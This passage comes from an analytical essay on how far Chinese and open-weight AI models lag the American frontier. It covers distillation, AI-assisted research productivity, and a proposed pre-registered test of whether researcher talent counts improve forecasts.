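It then finds the values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, such as mathematics and software engineering. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

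*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi made an informal estimate for the model that Moonshot released in July 2026.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
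|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, April 2026 | the same | about 2 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open Chinese models and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models on its index | 4 months on average |
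| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | at least 4 months, probably 6 |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones, so its estimate for DeepSeek deserves more weight than the two-month figure implied by the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. The comparisons of open and closed models are only a proxy for comparing China and the United States, but the strongest open models of 2026 have been Chinese.

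Opinions about which country leads in AI can change before there is enough evidence, as happened with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models and suggested that an American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, it never gained full control, while the best models did so in about 20. These tests cover only cyber skills, and UK AISI and CAISI did not use the results to estimate the lead in months.

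The lag in months has probably narrowed, but the distance in capability may not have. A lag is the distance divided by the pace of the leader:

lag = capability gap / points gained by the leading models per month

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the leading score on Epoch AI's index rose by 28 points in 32 months, or about 0.9 a month. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2025, was 8.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, or about ten months at that rate. In 2026 the gap between open and closed models has averaged eight points, but only four months. The two comparisons differ slightly, but they suggest that the lag in months shrank mostly because the frontier advanced faster.

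Between 2019 and 2025, China's talent count overtook America's on one measure. For every 100 NeurIPS authors at American institutions, there were 19 at Chinese institutions in 2019, 67 in 2022 and 116 in 2025. A forecaster who expected equal talent to produce equal models would have predicted that Chinese models would no longer lag American ones by 2025, but they still lagged by several months. A forecast that the lag would stay at its past average would have been more accurate. American institutions also produced twice as many notable models per NeurIPS lead author as Chinese ones in 2025.

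Talent may still have an effect, since China might have fallen further behind without its new researchers. The evidence consists of only three observations of talent and one main rival, so many explanations fit it. The conference count also leaves out many people at America's secretive laboratories, so the true ratio may have risen less.

### Catching up without migration

When the scientists in the last section moved, they brought skills that papers alone did not convey. AI developers can also learn from abroad by reading published methods or by downloading open-weight models and studying or modifying them, which makes it harder to infer ability from flows of people. Downloading a model gives a team a strong starting point and lets it skip the most expensive step, though it doesn't teach the team to train a model from scratch.

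Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner does not have to publish anything, and nobody has to change jobs. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but that analysts also saw other explanations for the companies' progress. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that the practice could undercut export controls on chips.

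A recent delay at Z.AI suggests that distillation matters. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but has not done so. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size. If that is right, Z.AI's engineers partly made up for these constraints, and talent counts are meant to capture that kind of ability.

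Copying also affects what a lag means. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies deliberately slowed down. They separate homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and returning researchers.

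Two countries can both be six months behind the United States, one through its own research and the other by copying each new American model. If American progress stopped, the first would catch up in about six months and then pull ahead, while the second would catch up and then stall because it would have nothing better to copy. The lag alone cannot distinguish these countries, but talent counts could help. They would be most useful as a measure of how well a country could keep advancing without its rival.

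Talent falls on both sides of tilmanr and Schaeffer's division because they count returnees, but not researchers trained at home, as a route from the United States. DeepSeek's mostly home-trained staff suggest that researchers who never trained abroad can achieve a great deal. A falling stay rate in America would therefore be a poor warning of Chinese progress, which could continue even if every Chinese researcher in California stayed there.

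### When AI systems do part of the research

A headcount assumes that one researcher contributes about as much as another. AI agents that write code and run experiments weaken that assumption, because researchers with better tools can do more:

effective researchers = people × speed-up from AI

Suppose one country has 1,000 frontier researchers whose AI tools triple their output, while another has 2,000 whose weaker tools raise it by 20%. The first has the equivalent of 3,000 researchers and the second 2,400, although a headcount would put the second well ahead. These gains depend on having enough chips to run the AI tools. A laboratory can then add research labour by buying computing power, without recruiting anyone, so computing power becomes more useful relative to headcount for predicting which countries reach the frontier.

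It is hard to say how much AI speeds up researchers' work. The evaluation group METR argues in a 2026 note that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive with AI. But staff surveys are weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size, question wording and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discusses OpenAI figures showing that its researchers' spending on Codex, a coding agent, doubled every month. He takes this as a sign that they find it valuable, but adds that some of the growth may come from researchers who previously used ChatGPT for the same work. He does not see strong evidence that AI research is about to sustain its own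 acceleration.

Partial automation can also make some people more important. If AI does 80% of a project's work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed, the project takes 28% as long as before:

0.20 + 0.80 / 10 = 0.28

Human work now takes up 0.20 of that 0.28, or 71% of the time. A country short of people who can do that part, perhaps choosing which experiments to run, would be held back even if it had thousands of engineers for the rest. Existing counts do not separate out this group. They may also become a worse measure of talent in general, since tools that make papers easier to write will raise every count of people who have written one.

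AI agents could also make the number of people working at the frontier a less useful guide to which country will reach it next. If agents let 50 good engineers do what once took 500, more countries would have enough engineers. But if a few American laboratories keep the strongest agents to themselves, those countries would still lack the tools that make the smaller team possible.

### How forecasts include talent, and when the figures arrive

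Published forecasts usually treat talent as a general factor rather than using national counts. scaling01 lists it among the factors that determine the gap, along with the speed-up from new AI models. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) includes human research labour in a model of AI progress, and adds AI labour as systems become more capable. It models the world as a whole, so it cannot rank countries. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario, compares the United States and China. It gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power and imagines the government getting its leading companies to pool their work. The number of Chinese researchers has no comparable role in the scenario.

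Talent counts may forecast poorly partly because they come out late. Even conference lists, one of the faster sources, appear about six months after authors submit their papers. In 2026 the estimated lag between leading Chinese and American models was only four to eight months. By the time an analyst saw that a group of researchers had moved, their new employer might have released two more models.

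Delays in talent data matter less for longer-range forecasts. A stock built up over 20 years changes slowly, so the 2025 count is still informative about 2028. It might help forecast whether any Canadian company will be within a year of the frontier in 2031, but it is of little use for guessing whether DeepSeek's next model will narrow the gap by two months.

### A fair test

Researchers can easily find a talent count that explains past results because there are many to choose from. If six useless counts each had an even chance of beating a simple forecast, at least one would do so 98% of the time. A fair test must therefore fix the count, the formula and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome.

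In January 2027, forecasters could publish two sets of probabilities that each country will have a model within 12 months of the world's best at the end of 2028. The first set would use only the computing power available to the country's developers and their capability lag in 2026. The second would add one named talent count, in the version available in January 2027. Any improvement in accuracy would have to come from the count, since nothing else would differ.

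The organisers would also need to decide in advance how to treat difficult cases. They could assign each laboratory to the country where most of its technical staff work, which would make DeepMind's status clear. They should exclude models that only adapt another country's open weights. An independent evaluator should measure the lag with private tests, given how different DeepSeek's lag looked on its own benchmarks.

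The Brier score is a standard way to grade such probabilities. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In this hypothetical example, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates reach the target and the other three countries do not.

| Country | Computing power and past lag | With a talent count added | Outcome |
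|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 50% | 60% | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 40% | 30% | 1 |
| Canada | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Germany | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| India | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.212 | |

The simpler forecast wins because the talent count gave Germany and India higher probabilities. If Germany had also reached the target, the scores would have been 0.276 and 0.252, and the talent count would have won. Because one country can reverse the result, a single round would not show which method is better. The organisers could add six- and 24-month targets and repeat the forecast every year. The United States and Denmark would add little to the comparison, because both methods would be nearly certain about them.

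The two forecasters should predict China's lag in months. One would assume that the 2026 lag continues, adjusted for changes in computing power, and the other would also use the ratio of Chinese to American talent. Comparing their average errors would show whether the talent ratio improved the forecast. Both should record their assumptions about distillation, because American safeguards and the new chip rule arrived at almost the same time, and a slowdown in 2027 could come from either.

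### Questions the counts can help answer

Counts are more useful for finding countries that lack a minimum base of skilled people than for predicting which of the others will succeed. A team needs enough engineers to prepare data, keep thousands of chips running and fix a failing training run. DeepSeek's example suggests the base may be in the hundreds. If a careful search finds only 40 people with relevant experience in a country, and none of them has trained a large model, its government is unlikely to build a near-frontier system within two years with local staff alone.

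An analyst is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion where the data source covers few of a country's researchers. LinkedIn data alone would suggest that China has no talent base, so an analyst should check a low count against a source with different gaps, such as lists of conference authors. Even a correct low count holds only until researchers move. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes the United Arab Emirates as having top-tier models, and a rich country can recruit researchers from abroad if it does not train them at home.

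Counts by specialty could also reveal particular shortages. A country might have hundreds of people who design models but only five who can run a large cluster of chips, and more scholarships for AI doctorates would not fix that shortage. Counts by employer would show whether a country's specialists could regroup if one company failed. Before changing visa rules, a government could use counts by visa status to find out how many specialists would have to leave.
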